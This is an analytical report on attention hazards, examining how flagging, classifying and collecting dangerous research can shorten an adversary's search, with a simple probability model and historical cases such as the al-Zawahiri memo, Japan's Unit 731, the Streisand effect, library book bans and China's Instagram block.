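# Attention hazards from flagging, classifying and collecting dangerous research

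## What attention hazards are and why flagging can create them

An attention hazard is a risk that someone creates by pointing to dangerous information, even when the information is already public. It is one kind of information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. The idea matters most to people trying to control dangerous research, because every control begins with a judgement about which work is dangerous. A funder who refuses to pay for an experiment has to tell the applicant why, and an editor who holds back a paper has to consult reviewers. The judgement is itself information, which one of those people may leak or an outsider may infer from the missing grant or the delayed paper.

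In December 2026 a warning with almost no technical content had large effects. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, announced that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) named no algorithm, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods. Even so, a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). People who run computer systems learned that they should replace old encryption soon, but anyone who wanted to break encryption also learned that there was a weakness to find and that researchers with an AI model had found it.

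### Data, ideas and attention

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes falsehoods, whose dangers are more obvious. Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by the form in which information travels. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can turn into a working method without the specifics; sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to especially potent ideas or data, whether or not they are new.

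A school exam provides harmless examples of data, idea and attention hazards. The answer key is a data hazard, since a pupil who has it can cheat with no further effort. The thought that the teacher may reuse old questions is an idea hazard, since it contains no answers but a diligent pupil can use it to work them out. Suppose that last year's paper has sat unread on an open library shelf all term, and the teacher warns the class not to look at it. The warning is an attention hazard, since pupils learn from it that a paper any of them could already have read is worth reading.

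A risk of this kind need not end in harm, and people easily stretch the term "information hazard". The research group Convergence Analysis objects to two common uses. Some writers apply the term only to knowledge that hurts the person who learns it, as a spoiler hurts the viewer of a film, although Bostrom's definition is much wider. Others apply it to anything that might conceivably be risky. The group prefers "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and it advises against applying the label to a whole field such as biology. A label that broad is of little use either as a warning or to an adversary, meaning a person, group or state that would use the work to do harm. Bostrom points out that the better defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more an enemy could gain from reading their conclusions.

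### Why "it is already public" does not settle the matter

People who want to discuss a dangerous finding often argue that anyone can already look it up. This argument has force when the concern is a data hazard, but it is much weaker when the concern is an attention hazard. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, propose that information carries a high level of risk only if it adds significantly to the capacity for harm that widely available material already provides. But Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that further discussion of a public idea can do no further harm, because discussion makes the idea more salient, and an adversary with countless options does not know in advance which are worth pursuing.

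How much weaker depends on how many adversaries there are and how sophisticated they are. Lewis and colleagues argue that defenders facing a few highly sophisticated adversaries can share easily discovered hazards widely, since those adversaries probably know about them already or soon will. If defenders face many unsophisticated adversaries, publicizing even an easily discovered hazard is risky, because many of them would never discover it on their own.

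*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) divides the path from a new machine-learning capability to lasting misuse into awareness, deployment and sustained use. On its account, awareness involves believing that a capability is useful as well as having heard of it. A scammer who sees a use for voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's voice by software, may still have to persuade a superior that it works well enough to justify the cost. An authoritative third party can supply the argument. A warning from a respected laboratory would be good evidence for this purpose, even if it contained no new information.

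Lewis and colleagues give a historical example of a flag that drew attention to what it condemned. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons useful. This inspired Japan's own programme, which it used in the Second World War. The example shows that an adversary can take a prohibition as evidence that a weapon is worth having. But Lewis and colleagues mention it only briefly, citing a history by W. S. Carus, and their account doesn't show that Japan would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

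### Flagging, classifying and collecting

Controlling dangerous research usually involves several acts that expose different things, though discussions tend to treat them as one. Flagging a piece of work means putting any mark on it, public or internal, that identifies it as dangerous. Classifying it adds a formal rule about who may see it. Collecting means gathering flagged work, or only a list of it, in one place. In this report, a repository is any such collection.

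A public flag reaches everyone at once, but specialists can learn more from it than other readers. The general public learned from the cryptography statement that some encryption is weak. Specialists could learn more because the companies also said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards or the subject of some recent Anthropic papers. These details help operators decide what to replace, but they also help any adversary who employs specialists narrow the search.

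An internal flag reaches only insiders, but there can be many of them. For example, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires the lead researcher to determine, before applying for federal money, whether the proposed work meets or might meet the definition of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and to attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the researcher and a review committee of at least five people at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency then considers funding the work, the researcher and committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and the agency passes both to a single review body that serves the whole government. Agencies also send that body and the White House budget office the researchers' attestations for proposals they are considering funding, including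 negative ones.

The flag starts as one researcher's statement and ends as a file in a central office. Along the way it gains a careful account of what could go wrong, which the proposal may have lacked and which an adversary might well prefer to the proposal itself. The drafters evidently saw some of this risk. They suggest non-disclosure agreements for members of the institutional committees, tell the central body to keep sensitive details out of its annual public report, and list an information hazard among the negative consequences that reviewers should consider.

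Classification keeps the content from outsiders, but they may still notice that something is hidden. Bostrom expects an adversary who discovers the concealment to infer that the hidden idea is valuable and to invest more in exploring it. This inference should be easier where secrecy is rare. Lewis and colleagues quote a 1985 American directive under which the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", so a classified result in academic biology is unusual and stands out to colleagues in the field.

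A repository creates something new even when every item in it is public. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) started with 52,713 papers that biologists had posted on bioRxiv, a server for preprints (papers released before peer review). A keyword filter kept 2,361. The team then used GPT-4.1, a language model, to score the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and flagged the 232 papers that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion. The abstracts were already public, but the list of flagged papers did not exist before the screening. At the same rate, the whole filtered set would yield about 550 flagged papers, or roughly one in a hundred of the original preprints.

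How useful such a list is, whether to people trying to prevent misuse or to people planning it, depends on its precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact dangerous. Nobody knows that share for this list. Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale human check, and when the model scored the same abstracts three times, its agreement with itself met the usual minimum for tentative conclusions on only 8 of the 17 criteria and the standard for reliable conclusions on none. Random biology papers from outside the filtered set scored close to zero, so the method can at least tell relevant subjects from irrelevant ones. Sharma and colleagues did not test whether it can do the harder task of picking out the abstracts that would really help someone do harm.

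### Where the problem arises

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to suppress information makes it more widely known. It is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house drew a large audience to the photograph. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, the "rather dull" memoir of Peter Wright, a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

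Dual-use research is research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much of biology fits this definition. Lewis and colleagues point out that even knowledge of how a common medicine works could help someone counteract it, and they see no clear boundary around the dangerous research. Officials have therefore tried to define a smaller class, "dual-use research of concern", whose results someone could misapply with little or no modification to pose a significant threat.

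Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced abilities. The disputes are about making pathogens more transmissible or more virulent, which scientists do to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines. The American policy of July 2026 ended federal funding for the work it defines as dangerous. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the country's main society of microbiologists objects that the definitions are broad and that stopping the work will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

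A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method or program for using it. Security researchers commonly practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker first and delay publication until the maker has had a chance to fix the flaw. There is seldom a similar fix for a published biological method, which limits how far lessons from software apply to biology.

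### The case for flagging

Not flagging research is also dangerous, most obviously because researchers publish things whose risks they have never considered. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biosecurity, describe newcomers who are told to avoid a topic but cannot find out why, since the reasons might be hazardous too. They argue that under such a rule, discussion may move to unregulated forums, and dangerous ideas will spread "through well intentioned ignorance". Lewis and colleagues agree that keeping people uninformed raises the risk of accidental misuse.

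Reviewers also miss hazards when nobody has asked them to look. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, report that the US government's advisory board on biosecurity found that earlier US rules captured only a small fraction of the relevant work. Journals have done little better. In a trial between 2017 and 2019, several journals gave authors a free-text box to disclose oversight of dual-use research. Sharma and colleagues note that the box had no structure for recording how anyone had assessed the risk, and that it left the reporting to authors at publication. Authors can also avoid this disclosure step by posting a preprint.

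Defenders also need time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI gave this as a reason for testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and both now plan to replace their own vulnerable systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Other operators would need a warning to make the same decision. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe the same conflict for voice cloning. Researchers can limit the attention hazard by saying little to the press, but telephone companies and online platforms may not build protections until the public is worried.

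Restricting information can hurt defenders even where flagging it would not. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and with the journal's consent they withheld its genetic sequence. According to Lewis and colleagues, this sharply reduced the number of laboratories able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories did receive the organism, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins. The alarm had been largely mistaken, and secrecy had delayed the correction. If the researchers had warned the public but shared the sequence with qualified laboratories, the mistake might have been found sooner.

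Giving up flags altogether would lose most of these benefits. Whether a particular flag or repository is worth the exposure depends on two things: whether marking work as dangerous draws harmful attention to it, and whether gathering such work in one place makes that place a target.

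## How a danger label shortens an adversary's search

Bostrom argues that attention hazards arise because an adversary "faces a vast search task" among the possible ways to do harm, and anyone who points to a few especially potent ones shortens that search. For example, if defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemical weapons. Bostrom does not estimate how much work a label saves. A simple probability model gives a rough figure, which depends mostly on the label's precision.

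### A model of the search

Suppose an adversary has N papers, k of them useful, and can recognise a useful paper only by reading it. If the adversary reads the papers in random order, without repeats, finding the first useful one takes (N + 1)/(k + 1) readings on average. This is because the k useful papers divide the N − k useless ones into k + 1 stretches, counting the stretch before the first useful paper and the one after the last. Since the order is random, each stretch contains (N − k)/(k + 1) useless papers on average. The adversary reads the first stretch and then the first useful paper, which takes an average of (N − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(k + 1) readings.

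If 10 of 1,000 papers are useful, an adversary reading them in random order needs to read 1,001/11, or 91, on average to find the first useful one. Suppose an institution publishes a list of 20 papers it considers dangerous, of which 8 are useful and 12 are harmless. An adversary who reads only the listed papers, again in random order, needs to read an average of 21/9, or about 2.3. If the institution lists the same 8 papers with 392 harmless ones, the average rises to 401/9, or about 45.

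| What the adversary reads | Papers | Useful papers | Share useful | Average readings to the first useful paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pile | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 91 |
| The narrow list | 20 | 8 | 40% | 2.3 |
| The broad list | 400 | 8 | 2% | 45 |

Both lists catch the same dangerous papers, but the narrow one cuts the search to about 1/39 of its length and the broad one only to about half. As a rule of thumb, the speed-up is the list's precision divided by the share of useful papers in the whole pile. An adversary who wants 8 useful papers rather than one gains in the same proportion, and has to read about 728 papers without a list, 356 with the broad list and 19 with the narrow one.

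A list's size also limits how much it can help an adversary. A list that covers one paper in a hundred can make the search at most about a hundred times shorter, and only if it misses nothing useful. The language-model screening of biology preprints would flag roughly that share, so its list could shorten the search by anything from almost nothing to about a hundredfold, depending on its precision, which is unknown.

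### Narrow labels, broad labels and their costs

A safety office would like a precise list of dangerous research because it shows reviewers where to spend their time. The same list saves an adversary time by showing where to look. The more accurate a flag is, the more carefully an institution should guard it, because a carelessly compiled list does less damage if it leaks.

It would be a mistake to make flags broad on purpose, though, because this burdens researchers whose work is harmless. In the example, the broad list flags 392 of the 990 harmless papers (about 40 percent), or 49 for every dangerous paper it catches. The narrow list flags about 1 percent of the harmless papers, or one and a half for every dangerous paper. If each flag sets off a committee review like the one in the American gain-of-function policy, reviewers spend most of their effort on harmless papers and have less time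 for the eight dangerous ones. Researchers who see many mistaken flags may also stop taking the label seriously. Some of this burden is unavoidable in biology, where Lewis and colleagues expect a "fuzzy penumbra" of information with an intermediate degree of hazard.

Dilution is also easy to undo. Institutions usually attach other information to a flag, such as a score, a reason or a level of restriction, and an adversary can sort by it. If the compilers of the 400-paper list mark 20 entries as the most serious, they have published a narrow list inside the broad one. Public lists of software vulnerabilities are heavily diluted, since attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws on them, but attackers can also look for signs of which flaws matter.

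The model leaves out that real adversaries don't read at random and that some papers are more useful than others. In the model, an adversary who has the list also never reads outside it, which makes the two useful papers that the compilers missed less likely to be found than before. Most importantly, the model starts with an adversary who has already chosen a pile of papers to search. The two historical cases that writers on information hazards cite most readily concern an earlier decision about what kind of weapon to look into.

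### The al-Zawahiri memo

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee, about chemical and biological weapons. He said that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that people could make them simply, from materials that were easy to get. If he was right, public warnings had flagged a whole class of weapons for al-Qaeda.

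The memo's provenance is fairly good. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul from a man who said they had come from Atef's office. The newspaper published extracts on 31 December 2001. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* described the memo at the time as "apparently written by" al-Zawahiri, and Taipei Times (2002) reported that an American intelligence official had confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer. Cullison quoted the memo at greater length in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, reproduces much of that extract. The memo is also consistent with letters that American forces found near Kandahar, written to al-Zawahiri by a microbiologist who was trying to obtain materials for the programme.

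In the longer extract, al-Zawahiri has read most of a book about the weapons, found it useful, and copied out the references that looked worth following. He asks Atef to find someone who can get them. By his account, the warnings led him to the subject, and he then took a shortlist of references from the book.

It is less clear which warnings he meant. The usual candidate is a November 1997 television appearance in which William Cohen, the American defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar and described what that much anthrax could do to Washington. Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) states the connection as fact, but supports it in a note with a personal communication and his own earlier book. The earlier book is also the source for a story that someone found a photograph of Cohen and the sugar in Afghanistan. Pita and Gunaratna repeat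 that story only as an allegation.

Journalists also wondered whether they were to blame. In WNYC Studios' *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002), Peter Klein, a producer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, said that the memo gave him chills because he had made an award-winning report on how easily someone could start a smallpox epidemic. That report first aired in October 2000, a year and a half after the memo, so it can't have been the trigger, although earlier coverage could have been. Klein said that he and his colleagues took great care not to broadcast a recipe, and that nobody could build a weapon from press reports alone. He was probably right, but his defence addresses the worry about a data hazard, whereas al-Zawahiri was describing the effect of hearing repeatedly that such weapons were easy to make.

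### Other reasons for al-Qaeda's interest

The evidence does not fully support the claim by Lewis and colleagues that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its programme. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, dated al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. That attack made news around the world and would have drawn attention to such weapons even if no official had commented on it.

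Al-Qaeda also had its own reasons for seeking such weapons. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. In 1998, bin Laden declared that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's work on this threat after the September 11 attacks, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that the leaders wanted an attack on the scale of a nuclear explosion and chose weapons for their effect, with little regard for how easy they were to obtain. He thinks anthrax was probably a substitute in case the nuclear effort failed, and notes that al-Zawahiri called off a planned cyanide attack on the New York subway "for something better".

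This seems to conflict with al-Zawahiri's memo, in which the weapons' ease of production caught the enemy's attention and then al-Qaeda's. But he gave other reasons in the same memo, including that the weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones. The accounts are consistent if al-Qaeda already wanted to kill on a very large scale and the warnings helped steer it towards biology, which is the kind of effect Bostrom describes. The memo is good evidence that one senior leader believed this had happened, though he was also trying to persuade a colleague, and a reminder that the enemy feared these weapons would have helped.

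Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme does not seem to have got very far. Al-Zawahiri and Atef began it in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and after several months al-Zawahiri judged the early work "wasted effort and money". They sent a Pakistani microbiologist to look for a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed to get one, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in biology, had only months to work before the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar.

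Sources disagree about how close he came. Leitenberg, working from declassified documents, concludes that the group never obtained a disease-causing strain and had not begun laboratory work. The WMD Commission, in *Al-Qa’ida in Afghanistan*, part of a 2005 review of American intelligence, judged the biological programme "extensive" and "well-organized", and cited reports that the group had isolated its main agent. It added that questions remained about the reliability of those reports, and agreed that al-Qaeda had no large-scale capability. Harmouch now states as fact that the group obtained anthrax strains. Leitenberg's account deserves more weight on this point because outsiders can read the documents behind it, while the Commission cited classified material that it did not fully trust.

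Leitenberg argues that the warnings were wrong as well as unwise. In his view, officials greatly exaggerated how easily terrorists could make biological weapons, which aroused interest "in the wrong audiences". Even if the exaggeration led al-Qaeda to waste its time, relying on that effect would be risky, since a better-funded group might have kept going.

### The Geneva Protocol and Japan

The evidence is much weaker for the claim that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 encouraged Japan's biological warfare programme. In *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (2005), Tsuneishi, a historian who has studied the subject for thirty years, attributes the idea to one man, Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who led the programme. He introduces it with "It is said that" and cites no letter, speech or memorandum by Ishii. The oldest official document that historians have found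 about Unit 731, the largest of Ishii's secret units, dates from 1936.

A ban could plausibly suggest to a government that a weapon is worth having. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that the agreement belonged to the laws of war and did not limit the acquisition or stockpiling of the weapons. A government that took the ban as a hint could therefore make them without breaking the rule, as long as it did not use them. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* describes Ishii as thinking that a weapon the whole world wanted to outlaw might benefit an expanding Japan. But it also reports that he promoted bacteria as cheaper than conventional weapons, an argument he could have made without any treaty.

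The programme also had larger causes. Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, sets it against a background of nationalistic racism, militarism and powerful secret societies in the army. Ishii spent two years visiting research facilities in America and Europe before opening his laboratory in 1932, seven years after the Protocol. He had the approval of the army's top authorities, and Japan's occupation of north-eastern China gave him a place to experiment on people out of sight. The Protocol is barely a page long and covers bacteriological warfare in general, so in the search model it was an extremely broad label. It may have encouraged Ishii to start searching, but he still had to do almost all of the work himself.

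Ishii's network grew far larger than al-Qaeda's effort, with a staff of 10,045 by the end of 1939. Tsuneishi documents 850 people who had died in its experiments by July 1943, and the true total was higher. The project's military results disappointed its sponsors. An attack on the city of Ningbo in 1940 killed 106 people, and in 1941 Ishii admitted to a superior that spreading disease deliberately was harder than he had thought. In 1942 more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers died after entering an area that their own side had attacked, and the army's general staff lost confidence in the weapons. Yet Carus (2017) writes in *A Short History of Biological Warfare* that almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, most of them civilians, who died in these operations.

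If the Protocol did play a part, drawing attention to the subject had terrible consequences. Even so, Zanders credits the Protocol with laying the foundations for the later elimination of chemical and biological weapons, so the case is a poor argument against public prohibitions. Only the al-Zawahiri case has a document in which an adversary describes the effect, and neither case involves a label on a particular piece of research.

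### Whom a label helps most

A label should help a novice more than an expert, as Lewis and colleagues' distinction between unsophisticated and sophisticated adversaries implies. The search model gives this some numerical support. Suppose an expert can discard 900 of the 1,000 papers by their titles without losing any of the 10 useful ones. The expert then needs 101/11 readings on average, or about 9, so the narrow list saves the expert only about 7 readings, compared with nearly 89 for a novice.

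The real gap may be wider, because a novice may read a useful paper without recognising it and so gain nothing from a long search. A paper picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being useful if it comes from the pile and a 40 percent chance if it comes from the narrow list. A novice who uses the list benefits from the judgement of the experts who compiled it.

The usual reply is that unsophisticated groups seldom fail because they lack an idea. Leitenberg lists five things that a group must master to produce a biological weapon, from obtaining the right strain to dispersing the product, and knowing which weapon to pursue accomplishes none of them. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and technical resources but could get only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax. States have failed too, as Iraq did in its first attempts at chemical and biological weapons in the 1970s. Al-Zawahiri seems to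 have understood the problem, since he told Atef that finding a specialist would be the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to proceed. Al-Qaeda then searched for two years without finding a good enough one.

This is strong evidence about biological weapons in the 1990s, but it doesn't carry over to every field. Lewis and colleagues observe that the same information can be dangerous in a rogue state's hands but harmless in a would-be bioterrorist's. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state could build a nuclear weapon, while a single person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Where little work remains after the discovery, a label gives a novice most of what they need. Lewis and colleagues also warn that information is especially hazardous when it substitutes for a resource the adversary lacks, so a label on a paper that makes a difficult step easy could also help an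 adversary who lacks skill.

Harmouch disputes the reply even for biology. She argues that al-Qaeda did not lack technical ability, and that it has never carried out such an attack on the United States because American and allied agencies kept disrupting its work. She also argues that cheap gene-editing kits, commercial DNA synthesis and automated laboratory equipment are now lowering the technical barriers. Her claim about al-Qaeda is hard to reconcile with the documents from Kandahar, which record failures that came before any disruption. Her claim about falling barriers matters more for labels, because the value of a shorter search depends on how much work comes after it.

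If a novice reads one paper a day and needs a further 1,000 days to turn the idea into a weapon, the narrow list shortens the whole project by about 8 percent. If better tools cut the later work to 100 days, the same list shortens the project by almost half. But a label saves little time if an AI system can read all the papers in an afternoon.

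## When suppression increases public attention

A danger label helps an adversary who is already searching. Trying to suppress something can also bring it to the attention of people who weren't searching for it, because journalists and bystanders talk about the attempt. For example, the lawsuit behind the term "Streisand effect" drew attention to a photograph that almost nobody had looked at before.

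In 2003 Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman and an online photo seller for invasion of privacy, seeking $50 million. Her Malibu house appeared in one of thousands of photographs in a public record of erosion along the California coast. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that the photograph had been downloaded six times before the lawsuit, including twice by her lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, downloads passed 420,000. A court dismissed the case in December 2003.

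Obscure material is a bad candidate for public suppression, as these numbers help to illustrate. Suppose that six more people would have downloaded the photograph if Streisand had done nothing, that a successful lawsuit would have stopped all six, and that a backfire brings 420,000 extra downloads. Suing then reduces the expected number of downloads only if the chance of a backfire is below about 1 in 70,000. If 100,000 people would have downloaded the photograph anyway, that threshold rises to about 19 percent. A little-read paper in a specialist journal is closer to the first case. However, the calculation treats every download as equally harmful, which is plainly wrong for dangerous research.

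### Why suppression attracts attention

Attempts to suppress information seem to increase public attention to it because people find conflict interesting, they take the attempt as a sign that the information is valuable, and many of them resent suppression.

A conflict over suppression can interest people who don't care about the information itself. In 2012 a Scottish council banned nine-year-old Martha Payne from photographing her school lunches for her blog, and the national press covered the ban. Jansen and Martin report that the blog had already received 3 million hits in two months, so it is hard to tell how many readers the ban added.

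People rarely go to the trouble of hiding something worthless, so suppression suggests that the hidden material is valuable, whether as a story for a journalist or a capability for an adversary. In 2009 the commodities company Trafigura obtained a court order that stopped British newspapers from reporting a question in Parliament about the alleged dumping of toxic waste in the Ivory Coast, or mentioning that the order existed. *The Guardian* reported that it had been barred from covering a parliamentary question, without saying who had asked it or what it concerned, and Twitter users found the question overnight. The public record they had to search was small, so knowing that it contained something worth finding was enough.

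Suppressing information can cause resentment even when the information is minor. Phillip Bonaffini's wife died after catching an infection during heart surgery at an American hospital. The hospital settled his claim on condition that he not discuss the case in public, then sued him when a newspaper quoted him in 2002. National coverage made the hospital look cruel, and it quickly dropped the suit. People keep reading and sharing a story like this because it makes them angry, and some seek out information because they have been told not to.

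When information really is dangerous, a safety office may have to choose between angering people and revealing the information's value. If the office honestly explains why it is withholding a paper, people should be less angry, since most accept that some methods are too dangerous to publish. But an adversary can also learn from the explanation what the paper is useful for. If the office gives no reason, it protects the content but invites suspicion. Nyhan (2016), in *New Monkey Cage*, describes how the American government withheld 28 pages of a 2002 congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks, allegedly to protect its relationship with Saudi Arabia. The secrecy fuelled claims that officials were covering up Saudi complicity, and a congressional committee released the pages only in 2016.

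The outcome also depends on what each side does next. According to Jansen and Martin, censors limit outrage in five ways: they hide the censorship, disparage its target, reinterpret events in their own favour, use courts or other official bodies to make the process look fair, and intimidate or reward the people involved. Opponents can counter all of these, mainly by publicising the censorship. It was hard for Streisand to limit the outrage because her lawsuit was public and her demand for $50 million looked like bullying.

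A body that oversees dangerous research should avoid most of these tactics. It can, however, honestly keep research out of view by privately asking the author to withhold material. Few people need to know if the author agrees, but if the author or publisher refuses, the request itself can attract publicity. This happened in 1979, when the American government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

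### Whether secrecy makes information look better

Psychologists have tested part of the claim that secrecy signals value. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, ran three experiments on judgements about American foreign policy. In one, participants read favourable and unfavourable information about foreign political candidates and rated, from 1 to 5, whether to recommend them. The average rating was 2.53 when the researchers described the unfavourable information as secret and the favourable information as public, and 3.01 when they reversed the labels.

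In the other two experiments, participants judged the quality of government documents presented as either secret or public. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives mean ratings of 7.46 for secret and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11. Participants in the third experiment also thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information.

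Half a point on an 11-point scale is a small difference, and one of the experiments had only 56 participants, all undergraduates. Some readers also doubted that the participants were making a mistake. A commenter signing as Dick Heuer asked below Richey's article for evidence that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper. Nicholas Weaver, commenting on Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013), pointed out that someone writing a secret document can use secret sources as well as every public one.

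If these critics are right, the attention hazard is worse, because an adversary who trusts a secrecy label will find good material rather than waste time on poor material. However, participants in the experiments by Travers and colleagues already had the information in front of them, so the experiments did not test whether a secrecy label makes anyone look for a document they do not have.

### Banned books in American libraries

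Research on American book bans comes closer to measuring what people seek out. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) used a library supplier's monthly borrowing figures for 38 states. The figures covered January 2021 to June 2022, when school districts and public libraries were removing many books about race, gender and sexuality. The study identified 468 banned titles and concentrated on the 25 most often banned.

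Borrowing might rise after a ban for reasons that have nothing to do with it, such as the time of year. To allow for this, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how borrowing of a title changed after a library or school district first banned it, and subtracted the change over the same months in 349 comparison titles, which had been about as popular beforehand but dealt with other subjects. The design was staggered, meaning that different titles had their first bans in different months, so no single event in the news is likely to explain the result. In simplified form, the model was:

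log(borrowing) = title effect + state effect + month effect + β × (1 if the title has been banned, otherwise 0)

Borrowing of the 25 titles rose by about 12 percent relative to the comparison titles over the six months after the first ban (β = 0.113, and e^0.113 ≈ 1.12). The two groups had followed similar trends before the bans, and the effect disappeared when the researchers gave the titles false ban dates. Borrowing rose by 11 percent even in states where no library had banned anything.

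The average conceals large differences between titles:

| Banned titles | Estimated change in borrowing |
|---|---|
| The 25 most often banned | +12% |
| Those of the 25 by less experienced authors | +25% |
| Those of the 25 by more experienced authors | about zero |
| Those of the 25 with high visibility on Twitter | +25% |
| Those of the 25 with low visibility on Twitter | about zero |
| The other 443 | about zero |

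The bans seem to have worked as advertising. They helped little-known authors, but only when people talked about the book. Libraries banned about 80 percent of the 468 titles only in batches of eight or more, and readers learn little about any one book from a ban on a whole batch. A mass ban is like the broad list in the search model in that both spread attention too thinly to help much.

A typical ban probably has a much smaller effect than 12 percent. The researchers chose the 25 titles because libraries banned them repeatedly during the study period, and the attention from an early ban may have prompted later ones. The bans were also local, so a reader could usually find the book elsewhere, and the data do not show what happened at the libraries that imposed them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues warn that their results do not extend to a national ban. The findings are therefore more relevant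 to a public flag on a preprint that stays online than to a paper that nobody can obtain.

### The Instagram block in China

A government can also increase access to forbidden information without making anyone curious about what it has just banned. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, the average number of people posting each day in their sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376.

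The block therefore removed nearly half of the active users, but the other 53 percent must have been getting around it. They usually used a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer in another country. In one day, the app VPN Express rose from 1,229th to 6th place among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the block to keep using Instagram.

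Anyone who installed this software to look at photographs could also reach sites that China had blocked for years. Many of the new users joined Twitter and Facebook, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and followed Chinese activists. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect" and distinguish it from a backlash, in which censorship makes more people want the censored material, out of anger or curiosity. In this case, fewer people used Instagram after the block. Those who kept using it were mostly the people most accustomed to it, and they came across political material as a side effect of keeping up the habit.

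Something similar could happen if a preprint server suddenly barred a kind of work that many scientists relied on. They might move to a less supervised site for ordinary reasons and find more dangerous material there. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish similarly worry about discussion moving to unregulated forums. But Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when the restriction is sudden and people have no good substitute for what they lost. Few scientists would change their habits over a single withheld paper.

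### Quiet successes and weak demand

Nobody knows how often suppression backfires. Collections of Streisand cases include only the attempts that became famous, and Jansen and Martin point out that these collections have no control group. They think the more powerful side usually wins, since schools and workplaces routinely ban things without any backlash. The most successful attempts never enter the record. Soviet censors, for example, cut passages from the official "complete" works of Lenin and hid the cuts, which became known only when the archives opened after the Soviet Union collapsed.

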